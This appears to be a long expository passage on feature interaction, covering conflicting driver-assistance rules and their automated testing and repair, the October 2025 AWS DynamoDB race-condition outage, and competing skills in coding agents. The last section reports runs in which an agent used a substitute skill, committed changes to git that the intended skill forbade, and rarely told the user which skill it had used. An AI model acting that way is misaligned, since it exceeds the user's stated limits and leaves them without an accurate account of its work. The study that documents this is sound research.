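1. If the car is slower than the car ahead, cruise control wins.
2. If the car is over the speed limit and close to the sign, sign recognition wins.

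These numbers are illustrative. A car is travelling at 72 km/h behind another travelling at 90 km/h, and there is a 50 km/h sign 80 metres ahead. "Close" means within 40 metres. Cruise control accelerates the car at 1 m/s². The table shows one step per second, though a real system decides more often.

| Time | Speed | Distance to sign | Cruise control | Sign recognition | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
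| 0 s | 72 km/h | 80 m | accelerate | no command | cruise control |
| 1 s | 76 km/h | 59.5 m | accelerate | no command | cruise control |
| 2 s | 79 km/h | 38 m | accelerate | brake | cruise control |
| 3 s | 83 km/h | 15.5 m | accelerate | brake | cruise control |

Less than a second later, the car passes the sign at about 85 km/h. Keeping up with the car ahead was correct for cruise control, and braking was correct for sign recognition. But the first rule applied at every step, so the component never checked the second.

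Swapping the rules alone does not slow the car to 50 km/h before the sign. Sign recognition would take over at two seconds, with 38 metres left, and braking at 3 m/s² the car would still pass the sign at about 58 km/h. If "close" also changes to 60 metres, braking starts a second earlier and the car slows to 50 km/h about 18 metres before the sign.

### Scoring a near-failure

Engineers have to find this conflict before they can fix the rules. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used *search-based testing*, in which a program scores each test by how close it came to a failure and then alters the most promising tests to get closer.

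The researchers called IEE's two systems SafeDrive1 and SafeDrive2. Both were executable models that engineers build before writing the final software, and they differed in their integration rules. The researchers ran them in PreScan, a simulator that models the physics of cars and pedestrians. Each test set the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, along with the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog.

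The program had a separate target for every combination of a branch in the integration component and a safety requirement. A branch is one of the paths the component can take through its rules. For each target, the score at a given time step is

- B + 2, if the component has not taken the branch
- U + 1, if it has taken the branch but has not unsafely overridden the responsible feature
- F, if it has done both

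B measures how far the test is from reaching the branch. U measures how far the component is from an *unsafe override*, such as braking less hard than the responsible feature commanded. F measures how far the car is from breaking the requirement. The program converts each raw distance x to x/(x + 1), so metres and km/h both become numbers between 0 and 1. A test's score for a target is its lowest score at any step, and a score of 0 means the test has found a failure.

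In the speed-limit example, the branch is the one where cruise control takes priority, and the responsible feature is sign recognition. Once cruise control has overridden a command to brake, only F remains. For speed limits, the raw distance is 1 divided by the excess speed in km/h, and it drops to 0 at an excess of 10 km/h. A test with the car 2 km/h over the limit therefore scores 0.33, and one with it 5 km/h over scores 0.17. Neither counts as a failure, but the second is closer to one, so the program ranks it higher. For pedestrians, the raw distance is the gap between the car and the person.

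### How the search proceeds

The search algorithm, FITEST, works as follows:

1. It creates random tests, as many as there are targets, and spreads them out to cover varied traffic situations.
2. It simulates each test and calculates its score for every target. It saves any test that scores 0 and removes the target that the test has reached.
3. It picks pairs of good tests, mixes their settings and makes small random changes. If this produces an impossible situation, such as a "leading" car that starts behind, it replaces the invalid settings.
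4. It simulates the new tests, again saving those that reach a target.
5. For each remaining target, it keeps the one test, old or new, that came closest. It then returns to step 3, until it has reached every target or 12 hours have passed.

One test can be the closest for several targets, so the number of tests tends to shrink from round to round. Fewer tests make a round shorter, since a single simulation can take a few minutes. An earlier algorithm that always kept 50 tests took more than 24 hours to run ten rounds.

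Random testing is slow to find failures that need several unusual conditions at once. Suppose a failure requires three settings to fall within narrow ranges, and a random choice has a one-in-ten chance of hitting each. One random test in a thousand will produce the failure, so at two minutes per simulation, finding it would take 33 hours on average. A search that scores each test can keep one correct setting when it improves the score, then vary the others. This advantage disappears if the score does not improve until all three are right.

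Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran no random baseline, so they did not test this argument on their cars. They relied instead on earlier studies in which the algorithm underlying theirs had beaten random search at testing small units of code. They compared three ways of scoring. The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in 12 hours, over 20 runs.

| What the score included | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
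|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and broken requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, unsafe overrides and broken requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three versions covered every branch of the integration component in every run. A developer who stopped testing at full branch coverage could therefore have missed most of these failures. In the speed-limit example, any test where cruise control takes priority covers the relevant branch, but the failure occurs only if there is also a sign at the right distance.

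A test counted as an interaction failure only if it broke a requirement with all four features running but not when the responsible feature ran alone. This criterion applies the formal test for feature interaction to one traffic situation at a time.

The researchers showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random, with videos of the full system and of the responsible feature running alone. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused all four, said they had not known about them, and identified ways to change the integration component. This is good evidence that the search finds real faults in the models, although the engineers judged only those four.

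The method treats the features as black boxes, which suits a carmaker that buys them from suppliers, but it needs access to the integration component's code. It also assumes that each safety requirement belongs to one feature and that one command is clearly safer than another. Harder braking was always safer in these simulations, which had no car behind, but on a busy road it might cause a rear-end collision.

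### Repairing the rules automatically

The 2020 study introduced ARIEL, a program that repairs integration rules. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tried it on two systems with the same four features and 204 rules each. The first system failed four of the nine tests developers had written for it, and the second failed two of its seven.

ARIEL first has to work out which rule is at fault. Each test runs for 1,200 time steps and passes through many rules, so standard methods find nearly all of them equally suspicious. ARIEL concentrates on the rules in use at the moment of failure and gives more weight to severe failures. It calculates the suspicion attached to a piece of the rules as

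suspicion = W / (P + F)

W is the share of failures, weighted by severity, in which the component was using that piece when the test failed. P and F are the shares of passing and failing tests that used the piece at any time.

ARIEL then picks a piece at random, favouring suspicious ones, and either changes a threshold or operator or moves a rule up or down the order. It reruns all the tests. If the change makes some failures less severe without making others worse, ARIEL keeps it as a partial repair and builds on it. For the speed-limit conflict, it swapped the two rules and increased the distance at which sign recognition takes over.

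ARIEL repaired every failure in all 20 runs on each system, taking an average of five hours on the first and 11 on the second. Three simpler methods had 16 hours each. Making one random change to the original rules never fixed everything, while making several at once succeeded in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and five of 20 on the second. Genetic programming, which develops a group of candidate repairs together, never succeeded because it had time for at most two rounds.

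When the researchers asked the company's engineers to fix the same failures by hand, the engineers nearly always suggested adding a rule. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they agreed that changing existing rules was better where possible, since a longer list is harder to maintain and may introduce new faults. They also said they could not have worked out such changes themselves.

ARIEL cannot add rules, so it cannot fix a failure caused by a missing one. It also depends on the tests correctly representing what the car should do. Passing nine tests does not rule out a new failure in another traffic situation, and the evaluation did not include a new search for failures in the repaired rules.

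### One resolver for each variable

Bocovich and Atlee give each *controlled variable*, such as acceleration or steering angle, its own *resolver* instead of writing rules about which feature takes priority. This small program collects all the values that features request for the variable and calculates one result. It needs no information about which features made the requests, or how many there are.

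The right calculation depends on the variable. For acceleration, the resolver takes the lowest value. For steering it takes the average, and for a warning chime it selects the most urgent sound. For brake pressure it normally takes the highest value that safety features request, but it takes the average if the car is swaying, because several features may be acting to steady it at once.

In the speed-limit example, cruise control requests an acceleration of +1 m/s² and sign recognition requests −3 m/s². The resolver chooses −3, so the car brakes even though nobody has written a rule for that pair of features. Sign recognition would still have to request braking early enough.

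Bocovich and Atlee examined 24 car features and found only six variables that more than one feature controlled. Six resolvers, one for each variable, could therefore replace decisions about as many as 276 pairs of features. But someone still has to sort requests into broad categories and rank them. In this design, a driver pressing the accelerator takes priority over safety features that would slow the car. The researchers were testing whether their notation could express useful strategies, and did not claim that these strategies were right for a real car.

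Resolving conflicts separately at each step can also make a car's motion jerky. Suppose cruise control is set to 100 km/h and a speed limiter to 90. Whenever the car exceeds 90, the limiter slows it down. Once the car is below 90, the limiter makes no request, so cruise control speeds it up again. *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee, 2017) reports that speed fluctuated less when the limiter could set an upper bound instead of requesting a particular speed.

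One resolver can also use another's result. For example, the steering resolver passes the next steering angle to the speed resolver, which slows the car if it would otherwise take a bend too fast. A lane change gets exclusive control until it finishes, unless the driver or an emergency feature interrupts it.

Zibaeenejad and colleagues tested 15 features with three types of resolver in PreScan. In one demanding scenario, the test car accelerated smoothly from 75 km/h to the 90 km/h limit, although cruise control was set to 100. Another car then cut in at 80 km/h, and the test car braked until it had a safe gap. When the driver asked to change lanes, the system blocked the change until a car in the blind spot had gone.

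The researchers wrote the features and scenarios themselves, so this is weaker evidence about unexpected failures than a search would provide. They also left out anti-lock brakes, traction control and stability control, which need such precise control that a general rule is unlikely to suit them. Averaging can also be dangerous, because if one feature steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, the average could take the car straight into it.

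### Newer tests, and cars that learn to drive

Recent work has made searching for failures more efficient. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a realistic simulator with a faster, simpler one. It first learns in which situations the two are likely to give the same pass-or-fail result, then uses the fast simulator for those situations and the realistic one for the rest. Across three driving scenarios, including emergency braking for a pedestrian, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search using only the realistic simulator. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same benefit.

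This addresses the shortage of simulation time that limited the 2018 search, but Sorokin and colleagues looked for any safety violation, not only those caused by feature interaction. They did not rerun features separately, so a failure could come from one faulty part.

Interactions also occur between cars. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that avoids a vehicle following a fixed script. When a second self-driving car replaces the scripted vehicle and keeps its start and destination, the two self-driving cars collide. Each car adjusts its path in response to the other, so a test with scripted traffic misses the problem.

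The program EVITA compares each path a car plans with the one it planned just before. If the two differ substantially and another car, a traffic light or a sign probably caused the change, EVITA counts an interaction. It then searches for situations with many different interactions and as few cars as possible. In tests with two driving systems, FrenetiX and Baidu's Apollo, it produced a greater variety of interactions than an earlier tool, DoppelTest. Greater variety makes a test more likely to expose a danger, but most interactions between cars are harmless, such as slowing down to let someone merge.

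In an *end-to-end* driving system, a neural network learns to turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. The system may have no separate cruise control or pedestrian protection, and no integration rules between them. Part of the 2018 score still works, because a program can measure the distance between a simulated car and a pedestrian without knowing how the car makes decisions. The other parts don't, because there are no rule branches to cover or overridden commands to detect. A tester also can't run the responsible feature alone to find out whether an interaction caused the failure.

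Near-failures are still useful for finding crashes in such systems. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that uses near-failures to decide where to search, and tests it on end-to-end and modular systems. The method found more than twice as many failures as a random approach, a comparison the 2018 study did not make. ARIEL could repair a failure by swapping two rules, but an end-to-end network has no such rules, so developers may have to retrain it. If they add a separate emergency brake as a safeguard, the car again has two features that can issue conflicting commands, and needs a rule to choose between them.

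## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

In a car, integration rules decide which feature's command reaches the brakes. When several programs change the same record without such rules, the result can depend on which one acts first. Engineers call this a *race condition*. A race condition caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and databases to other companies. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, an AWS database, in the company's northern Virginia region. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025) reports that thousands of sites and apps crashed or ran badly, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop.

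AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the event ended at 14:20 the next day, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. Engineers had repaired DynamoDB itself in under three hours. The rest of the outage came from later failures in the systems that manage AWS's servers and check their health.

### A Planner and three Enactors

Computers connect to each other by numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into these addresses, and *What is DNS?* (Jacobson, 2025) calls it the internet's phone book. A program that needs DynamoDB in northern Virginia looks up `dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` and gets the address of a *load balancer*, which shares requests among many servers. During the outage, the lookup returned no address and no error message. DynamoDB's servers were running, but programs could not make new connections to them.

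DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and their capacity changes often, so AWS automated the upkeep of its DNS records. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a *plan*, a text file that lists which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, applies the plan through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. A copy of the Enactor runs in each of three *availability zones*, which are separate groups of data centres, so a failure in one zone cannot stop the updates.

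*AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explains how an update works. The Enactor builds a complete new set of records for each plan, then changes a single pointer so that DynamoDB's public name leads to the new set. The older sets remain for a while, and an operator can go back to one by changing the pointer again.

Before changing a name's records, an Enactor takes a *lock*, which stops the other two from changing the same name while it holds the lock. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. All three usually wait about equally long, but that night one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing new plans.

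### How the clean-up emptied the record

The table follows the delayed Enactor, A, and a faster one, B. The plan numbers are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Public name leads to | Why the rule makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the current plan, 109. | plan 109 | The check stops an Enactor from undoing newer work. |
| 2 | A cannot get the lock, so it waits and retries. The Planner writes plans up to 145. | newer plans, as the other Enactors apply them | A short delay should not leave a name on an old plan. |
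| 3 | B applies plan 145. | plan 145 | Traffic should follow the latest capacity. |
| 4 | B begins to clean up plans much older than 145. | plan 145 | Old records would otherwise accumulate in Route 53. |
| 5 | A finally gets the lock and applies plan 110. | plan 110 | A is still retrying, as in step 2. |
| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110. | nothing | Plan 110 is 35 versions old. |

Enactor A checked its plan only once, in step 1, and by step 5 the result was out of date. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. The lock did not prevent it, because it controls when an Enactor may write, not whether its plan is still current.

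Howard said that the designers had considered that an old plan might replace a newer one, and had accepted this because an Enactor would soon apply a newer plan again. They had not imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use. Without the clean-up, customers would probably have received slightly outdated addresses for a short time. If there had been only one Enactor, no old plan could have followed a newer one. This was a feature interaction because the empty record required both the clean-up and the delayed copy.

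The next update should have filled the empty record, but a rollback feature prevented this. Whenever an Enactor changed the main pointer, it also saved a second pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could go back to it. It made both changes as one *transaction*, meaning that either both succeeded or neither did. Once plan 110 was gone, the code could not save a pointer to it, so the transaction failed and none of the three Enactors could apply another plan.

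Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this was the real bug and that the race only exposed it. If someone had deleted the active records by hand, the Enactors would have stopped too. The argument is right about the length of the outage, since Howard also said that DynamoDB would have recovered very quickly if the Enactors had kept working. But the race would still have emptied the record, and even a brief loss would have cut off new connections across the region, so AWS had to fix both faults.

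Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback. Engineers had added all five to make the system more reliable. Route 53 worked normally throughout. APNIC's *Is it really always the DNS?* (2025) quotes Paul Tagliamonte's rule that if the story would still make sense with any other table of names and addresses in place of DNS, DNS was not the cause.

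### Finding the fault

A smaller network fault had begun in the same minute and misled both an automated diagnosis and the engineers. According to Gergely, the engineers worked on the network until 00:26, when somebody noticed that the fault there could not explain DynamoDB's failure. One alarm had pointed directly to the cause, but Howard said it took 15 minutes to find among the hundreds going off.

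AWS reports that engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records by 00:38. They then had to repair the records by hand for the first time, and many of their tools relied on the Enactors. At 01:15 they gave some of AWS's internal services the correct addresses directly. At 02:25 they restored the public record by pointing it to a backup set that the clean-up had left in place. Some customers had to wait until 02:40 because DNS servers temporarily store answers, including the answer that a name has no address.

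### Leases and retries

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, depended on DynamoDB. EC2's DropletWorkflow Manager holds a *lease*, or temporary claim, on each physical server. To renew a lease, the manager has to check the server's state every few minutes, using DynamoDB. From 23:48 these checks failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

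When DynamoDB returned at 02:25, the manager tried to re-establish leases across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them. It put the failed attempts back in the queue and soon was making no progress, a state AWS calls *congestive collapse*.

Suppose the manager can process 100 requests a minute and a request expires after five minutes. If 10,000 requests arrive together, the first 500 succeed and the other 9,500 expire before their turn. If the manager still spends time on each expired request and puts it at the back of the queue, the request waits another 95 minutes and expires again. The manager is always busy, but it establishes no more leases. If engineers empty the queue and admit only 400 requests at a time, each batch takes four minutes and every request succeeds.

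AWS's engineers did something similar, although they had no established procedure for this failure. After trying other measures, at 04:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager, which cleared the machines' queues. By 05:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered, the manager had leases on all the servers.

Retrying works well when a fault is brief and affects few requests, but when overload causes the failures, each retry adds to the overload. A *metastable failure* is an overload that continues after its original cause has gone. Brooker (2021) notes that people in control systems, health care and operations research have long known about such problems.

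Gupta (2025), in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, describes an earlier example at Facebook in 2010. The company's cache servers replaced any invalid setting with a fresh copy from a database. Then someone stored an invalid setting in the database itself. All the servers queried the database at once, overloading it with hundreds of thousands of queries a second. The servers treated its error messages as more invalid settings and sent more queries. Facebook had to take the whole site offline before the database could recover.

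Retries can also cause trouble when two services adapt at different speeds. *RetryGuard* (2025) reports an experiment with DynamoDB and Lambda, an AWS service that runs short programs on demand. Lambda adapted to a change in traffic almost immediately, but DynamoDB rejected some requests, which Lambda retried under its default settings. DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise, and its cost rose by about 20%.

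### Health checks that removed working servers

EC2 could start virtual servers again at 05:28, but each one needed network settings before it could communicate. Another program, the Network Manager, had hours of delayed updates to send. It fell behind from 06:21, and delivery times did not return to normal until 10:36.

The delay affected AWS's Network Load Balancer, a service that distributes customers' traffic among their servers. A separate system regularly checks the service's equipment and removes anything unhealthy from DNS, which is sensible when a machine has broken down. That morning the system was checking new servers whose network settings had not arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The system removed the equipment after a failed check, put it back into service when the next check succeeded, and removed it again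 after another failure.

This oscillation put extra load on the checking system and slowed it down. The delays triggered automatic *failover*, which took capacity out of service in some availability zones. If an application's remaining capacity could not handle its traffic, users got connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52. At 09:36 engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 14:09, shortly after EC2 recovered.

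The health checks treated a missing reply as a sign of a broken machine, but a missing network setting could also be the cause. There was a similar error in the smart-home app that responded to a robot vacuum as if it were a resident, but AWS's checks repeated their error across many machines and made the shortage worse.

Other automatic repairs failed for related reasons. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, replaces machines whose access credentials have expired. Because EC2 could not supply new machines, these replacements stalled and left some customers' systems unavailable. AWS finished restoring them at 04:05 on 21 October.

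### Amazon's remedies

The summary lists five measures, of which two address the race and three address the spread of the failure.

| Measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Turn off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until engineers have fixed the race | the race |
| Add protections against applying incorrect DNS plans | the race |
| Limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks | the spread |
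| Test how EC2's lease manager recovers, in addition to existing tests at large scale | the spread |
| Limit new work in EC2's network-update system according to the length of its queue | the spread |

Turning off the automation was safe because DNS kept using each region's last plan. Howard said that engineers had fixed the race and validated the fix by 22 October. They installed it in one region by 24 October and in all regions by 28 October.

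His team is also dividing DynamoDB into *cells*, each with its own DNS name and DNS management system, so that a similar race would affect one cell rather than a whole region. The team is considering a slow route for routine plans and a fast one for emergencies. Most plans concern capacity changes that can wait for hours, and Howard thought that the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had written fewer plans. However, an emergency route that engineers seldom use may not work when they need it.

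Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) points out that the limit on removing capacity is more automation, and so may introduce new failures. For example, it could keep broken equipment in service if a large part of a zone really failed. The limit still seems worth that risk, given how much healthy capacity the checks removed during the outage. But none of the five measures ends the lease manager's dependence on DynamoDB.

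### What could have caught the race

Gupta considers the race a basic error because students of distributed systems learn early not to assume that a program will run fast enough. Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* calls this kind of reaction hindsight bias, since almost any fault looks obvious once someone explains it. The useful question is which method would have led an engineer to look at this particular sequence of events.

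Model checking can find the sequence. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a small model from AWS's public account, with one Planner and two Enactors. He used SPIN, the model checker that Holzmann and Smith had applied to telephone software, and gave it this property:

□(a plan is active → no Enactor has deleted it)

SPIN found a violation in which the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts its clean-up, deleting plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3, which the faster one deletes when it resumes the clean-up. SPIN had earlier produced essentially the same counterexample for a similar property, in a run that stored 23,201 states.

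Whether a model shows the race depends on how finely it divides the Enactor's work. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes how ChatGPT translated Younas's model into TLA+, another language for formal models. The translation treated an Enactor's work as a single uninterrupted step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once the work was split into three steps: receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. To reproduce the race, a model therefore needs at least two Enactors, a clean-up, and the possibility that one Enactor acts between another's steps.

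Neither reconstruction includes the rollback pointer. In both models, an Enactor can still apply a new plan after the deletion, so the models reproduce the empty record but not the failure to repair it. Younas also acknowledges that he knew what he was looking for.

AWS used model checking elsewhere in DynamoDB. Markus, writing on a discussion list for TLA+ users, quotes a report that model checking had caught subtle bugs in the database's replication protocol before release. The DNS system had no formal model until after the outage. When Howard's team built one, they found that the original design was correct and that later changes to the code had introduced the race. Checking the design at the start would have found nothing, and to catch the race, somebody would have had to update the model whenever the code changed. The team used Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the new model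 with the code. Amazon Q found the critical differences, along with some that were only simplifications in the model.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to find the race. Howard said that engineers might run a unit test a million times without seeing the right sequence, and that if it failed once, somebody might simply rerun it. A test could instead create the delay deliberately. It would have to pause one Enactor after its freshness check until the Planner had written enough newer plans for the clean-up to treat that Enactor's plan as obsolete. It would then have to release the paused Enactor after a second one had applied a newer plan but before the second one finished cleaning up. If the pause lasted for only a few plans, the test would miss the race, because the clean-up leaves recent plans in place.

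The test should also let the clean-up finish before it releases the delayed Enactor. Gupta's account of the outage gives this order, and AWS's gives the reverse. The public name would then point to a deleted plan, unless the Enactor checks that the plan still exists. With either order, the test must afterwards look up DynamoDB's name and confirm that the lookup returns addresses. To find the rollback fault, it must also confirm that the next plan takes effect.

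If A had repeated the freshness check at the moment of writing, it would have found plan 145 in force and discarded plan 110 instead of overwriting the newer plan. The check and the write would have to be a single indivisible operation, or another Enactor could still act between them. Route 53's transactions might have made this possible, because a transaction fails if a record has changed since the Enactor last read it. The Enactors' lock already relies on this behavior, and the same technique could protect the main pointer. The check would need an exception for operators who deliberately return to an older plan.

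Younas's fix goes further and makes the conflicting operations atomic, so no other Enactor can act partway through. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* explains that separate steps let Enactors work in parallel, and that combining them into one long step could make Enactors wait for a slow one.

A review on paper might also have found the problem. Entropic Thoughts applied *system-theoretic process analysis*, in which an analyst lists each command a program can give and asks when it would be dangerous. Deleting a plan is dangerous if the plan is active, and the analysis found that an Enactor apparently did not check this before deleting. The analyst also asks why an Enactor might fail to activate a plan when none is active, which leads towards the rollback fault that both models omit.

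Entropic Thoughts estimates that such an analysis would take about two hours. But Entropic Thoughts reconstructed the system from AWS's account of the failure and examined only the parts that contributed to it. An engineer reviewing all of DynamoDB beforehand would have had many more questions to answer, without knowing which one mattered.

### One program, one owner

Gupta describes the Enactors as agents without the machine learning, and they fit the basic definition of an agent. But they were copies of one program, with one owner and the same purpose. The conflict was between that program's functions, such as applying a plan and cleaning up, rather than between agents written by unrelated developers. The later failures involved services that different AWS teams build and run, but these were all still inside one company.

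AWS owned all the systems involved, which made the fault much easier to deal with. About an hour after the outage began, engineers who had written the Enactor were on the call. AWS could compare logs from several systems, switch off the automation in every region and correct all the copies with one code change. If three companies had each supplied an Enactor, one company's fix would not have stopped another's program from applying an old plan, so Route 53 itself would have had to reject old plans.

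## Skills installed together in a coding agent

A *coding agent* is a language-model agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Unlike AWS's Enactors, the features of a coding agent come from many unrelated authors, but they are all installed in one agent. They consist mostly of written instructions, and one model reads them and selects which to follow.

A *skill* is a folder of instructions for a particular job, such as writing a release note or reviewing code. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and the instructions. The folder may also include scripts. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and soon published the format as an open standard. Its coding agent, Claude Code, uses skills, as do OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot.

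### How an agent picks a skill

*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude Code chooses a skill in two stages. The model first sees each skill's name and at most 1,536 characters of description. If the user's request matches a description, the model then reads that skill's instructions. Two skills for the same job may have similar descriptions and very different instructions, but the model has to choose between them before it sees the instructions.

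A team can keep skills in a project's repository, so everyone working on the project gets them. A developer can also keep personal skills, which load in every project, and install plugins that bring more. If a personal skill and a project skill have the same name, Claude Code lists only the personal one, Gemini CLI uses the project's version, and Codex lists both. When the names differ, no rule decides between the skills, so how they combine depends on the model's judgement during each run.

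Two skills for the same job can end up installed together without anybody choosing the pair. Yan and colleagues worked out which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. They estimated that nearly one in four installed skills did the same job as another skill loaded with it. The share was 37% in projects that had copied a whole collection of skills and 19% in other projects. The true figures are probably higher, because public repositories rarely show developers' personal skills and plugins.

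### Four installations compared

Yan and colleagues selected 312 pairs of skills that did the same job and, for each pair, wrote one request that described the task without naming either skill. They then ran Claude Code with three models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. The study included 6,368 runs, counting follow-up experiments.

In each pair, A is the skill that the user installed on purpose and B is the similar one. The researchers listed A's *core functions*, which are requirements in its text that a competent model would usually not meet without the skill and that someone can check in the result. They fixed this list before any run and scored each run on the first three core functions that applied to the task. The table gives rounded results for the four installations.

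| Skills installed | Runs that used A | A's core functions fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70% | 57% |
| B alone | – | 46% |
| A and B | 50% | 55% |
| A and an unrelated skill | 64% | 57% |

Adding B reduced the use of A by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9. Most of the drop therefore came from B's similarity to A rather than from the longer list of skills. Even with only A installed, the models did not use it in 30% of runs.

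The average loss of core functions was small, at 2.6 points, partly because B's instructions often include the same requirements as A's. The loss was 5.6 points for core functions that only A requires, with no measurable change for shared ones. Replacing A with B led to a loss of 11 points, about four times the loss from installing both.

The share of tasks completed did not fall. It was 57.2% with A alone and 58.1% with B alone, and the small rise with both present could easily be chance. In a smaller check on Codex, with three OpenAI models and 193 pairs, the similar skill also reduced the use of A, by 18.2 points, and again did not lower task completion.

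### Substitution and interference

B can affect the result in two ways. In *substitution*, the agent uses B instead of A. In *interference*, the agent uses A, but B's presence changes the result, for example because the model also follows some of B's instructions.

One of Yan and colleagues' cases of substitution involves a project skill called "checkpoint", which saves a note so that somebody else can take over the work. Its instructions forbid any change to the state of git, the system that records a project's history. With only this skill installed, Haiku 4.5 wrote the note and did not change git's state. The researchers then added a similar skill called "checkpoint-2". Given the same request, the model used the new skill and committed the work, recording the changes in the project's history. The model did not mention in its final reply which skill it had used.

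In 113 runs the agent used B instead of A. The final reply named the skill in only one of those runs (0.9%), and no reply mentioned that the user had two suitable skills.

Runs that used neither skill accounted for 45% of the lost core functions, runs that used only B for 36%, and runs that used A, where interference would appear, for 20%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The share of runs that used neither skill rose from 30.3% to 38.0% when B was present, but it also rose to 36.0% with an unrelated skill. Beyond the effect of adding any skill, B mainly caused substitution.

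The order of the list had almost no effect on which skill the models used, but where a skill came from had a large effect. When B was a personal skill with the same name as A, Claude Code removed A from the list, and use of A fell by 35 points. The models still sometimes used A because in 29.2% of these runs they found its files in the project folder and read them. When B came from a plugin, the models used B in only 2.9% of runs.

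### Why a pass-or-fail benchmark misses the conflict

Most benchmarks for skills record whether the agent completed the task. That measure is poorly suited to this kind of conflict, because two skills compete for a request when both can do the job. In the "checkpoint" case, the agent committed the work but also produced the note, so such a benchmark would pass it.

Many skills also exist to control how an agent works, and a capable model could finish the task without them. Yan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 39 of 49 skills did not improve the pass rate. So losing one of those skills could not lower the pass rate, even if the skill contained the team's safety rules.

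This is the same problem as with the weakly specified remailer. "The task is complete" holds with either checkpoint skill, so a test of that property finds no interaction. "Git is unchanged" holds with the first skill alone but fails when both are present. Yan and colleagues used a language model to extract such properties from each skill's text, then checked them one by one. Scripts decided about a third of the checks, and the same model judged the rest. Two human raters checked samples of this work and agreed with the model fairly well.

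### A guard at the first read

In 97% of the runs where the agent opened B first, it had not yet changed any file, so a program can intervene at that point without having to undo anything.

Yan and colleagues wrote a *guard*, a small program that Claude Code runs before each action. If the model tries to open B before it has read A, the guard blocks the attempt and directs the model to use A. The guard continues to block B once A is in use. Like a telephone feature manager, it runs outside the features and requires no changes to them.

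The researchers tested the guard on 119 pairs for which at least one model had opened B first in the main experiment. They ran each case with and without the guard, 670 runs in all. After a refusal, the model switched to A 96% of the time. Of the core functions that only A requires, the share fulfilled rose by 9.1 percentage points with the guard over all runs, and by 17.8 points in cases where the model tried to open B first both times. Redirected runs did as well as runs in which the model had opened A first on its own.

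This is good evidence that the first read matters, because the researchers randomized when each version ran. But the guard requires someone to specify that the two skills compete and that A should take priority. It also discards everything in B, including instructions that A's author might have welcomed.

### When the model reads both skills

In the Claude Code runs, it was hard to separate interference between skills from the model's choice of which skill to use. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad removed that choice in *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) by putting both skill files into the model's instructions. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as commit messages and bug reports, with six rules in each skill. In every pair, one rule contradicted a rule in the other skill, one was the same in both, and three had nothing to do with the other skill. The remaining rule could coexist with its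 counterpart only if the model arranged the output carefully, for example when two different lines were each supposed to come last.

The seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when it was the only one installed. With a second skill for the same job, they followed 61% or 62%. An unrelated second skill made no difference, so the extra text did not cause the drop.

The contradiction explains little of this loss. A model that followed both skills as far as possible would satisfy 11 of the 12 rules, or 92%. A model that followed all of the first skill but only the shared rule from the second would satisfy seven, or 58%. The results are close to 58% because many outputs fit this second pattern. For example, one skill required a commit message to begin with a ticket number, and the other required a line explaining why the change was made. The model could have followed both rules, but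 it included the ticket number and left out the explanation.

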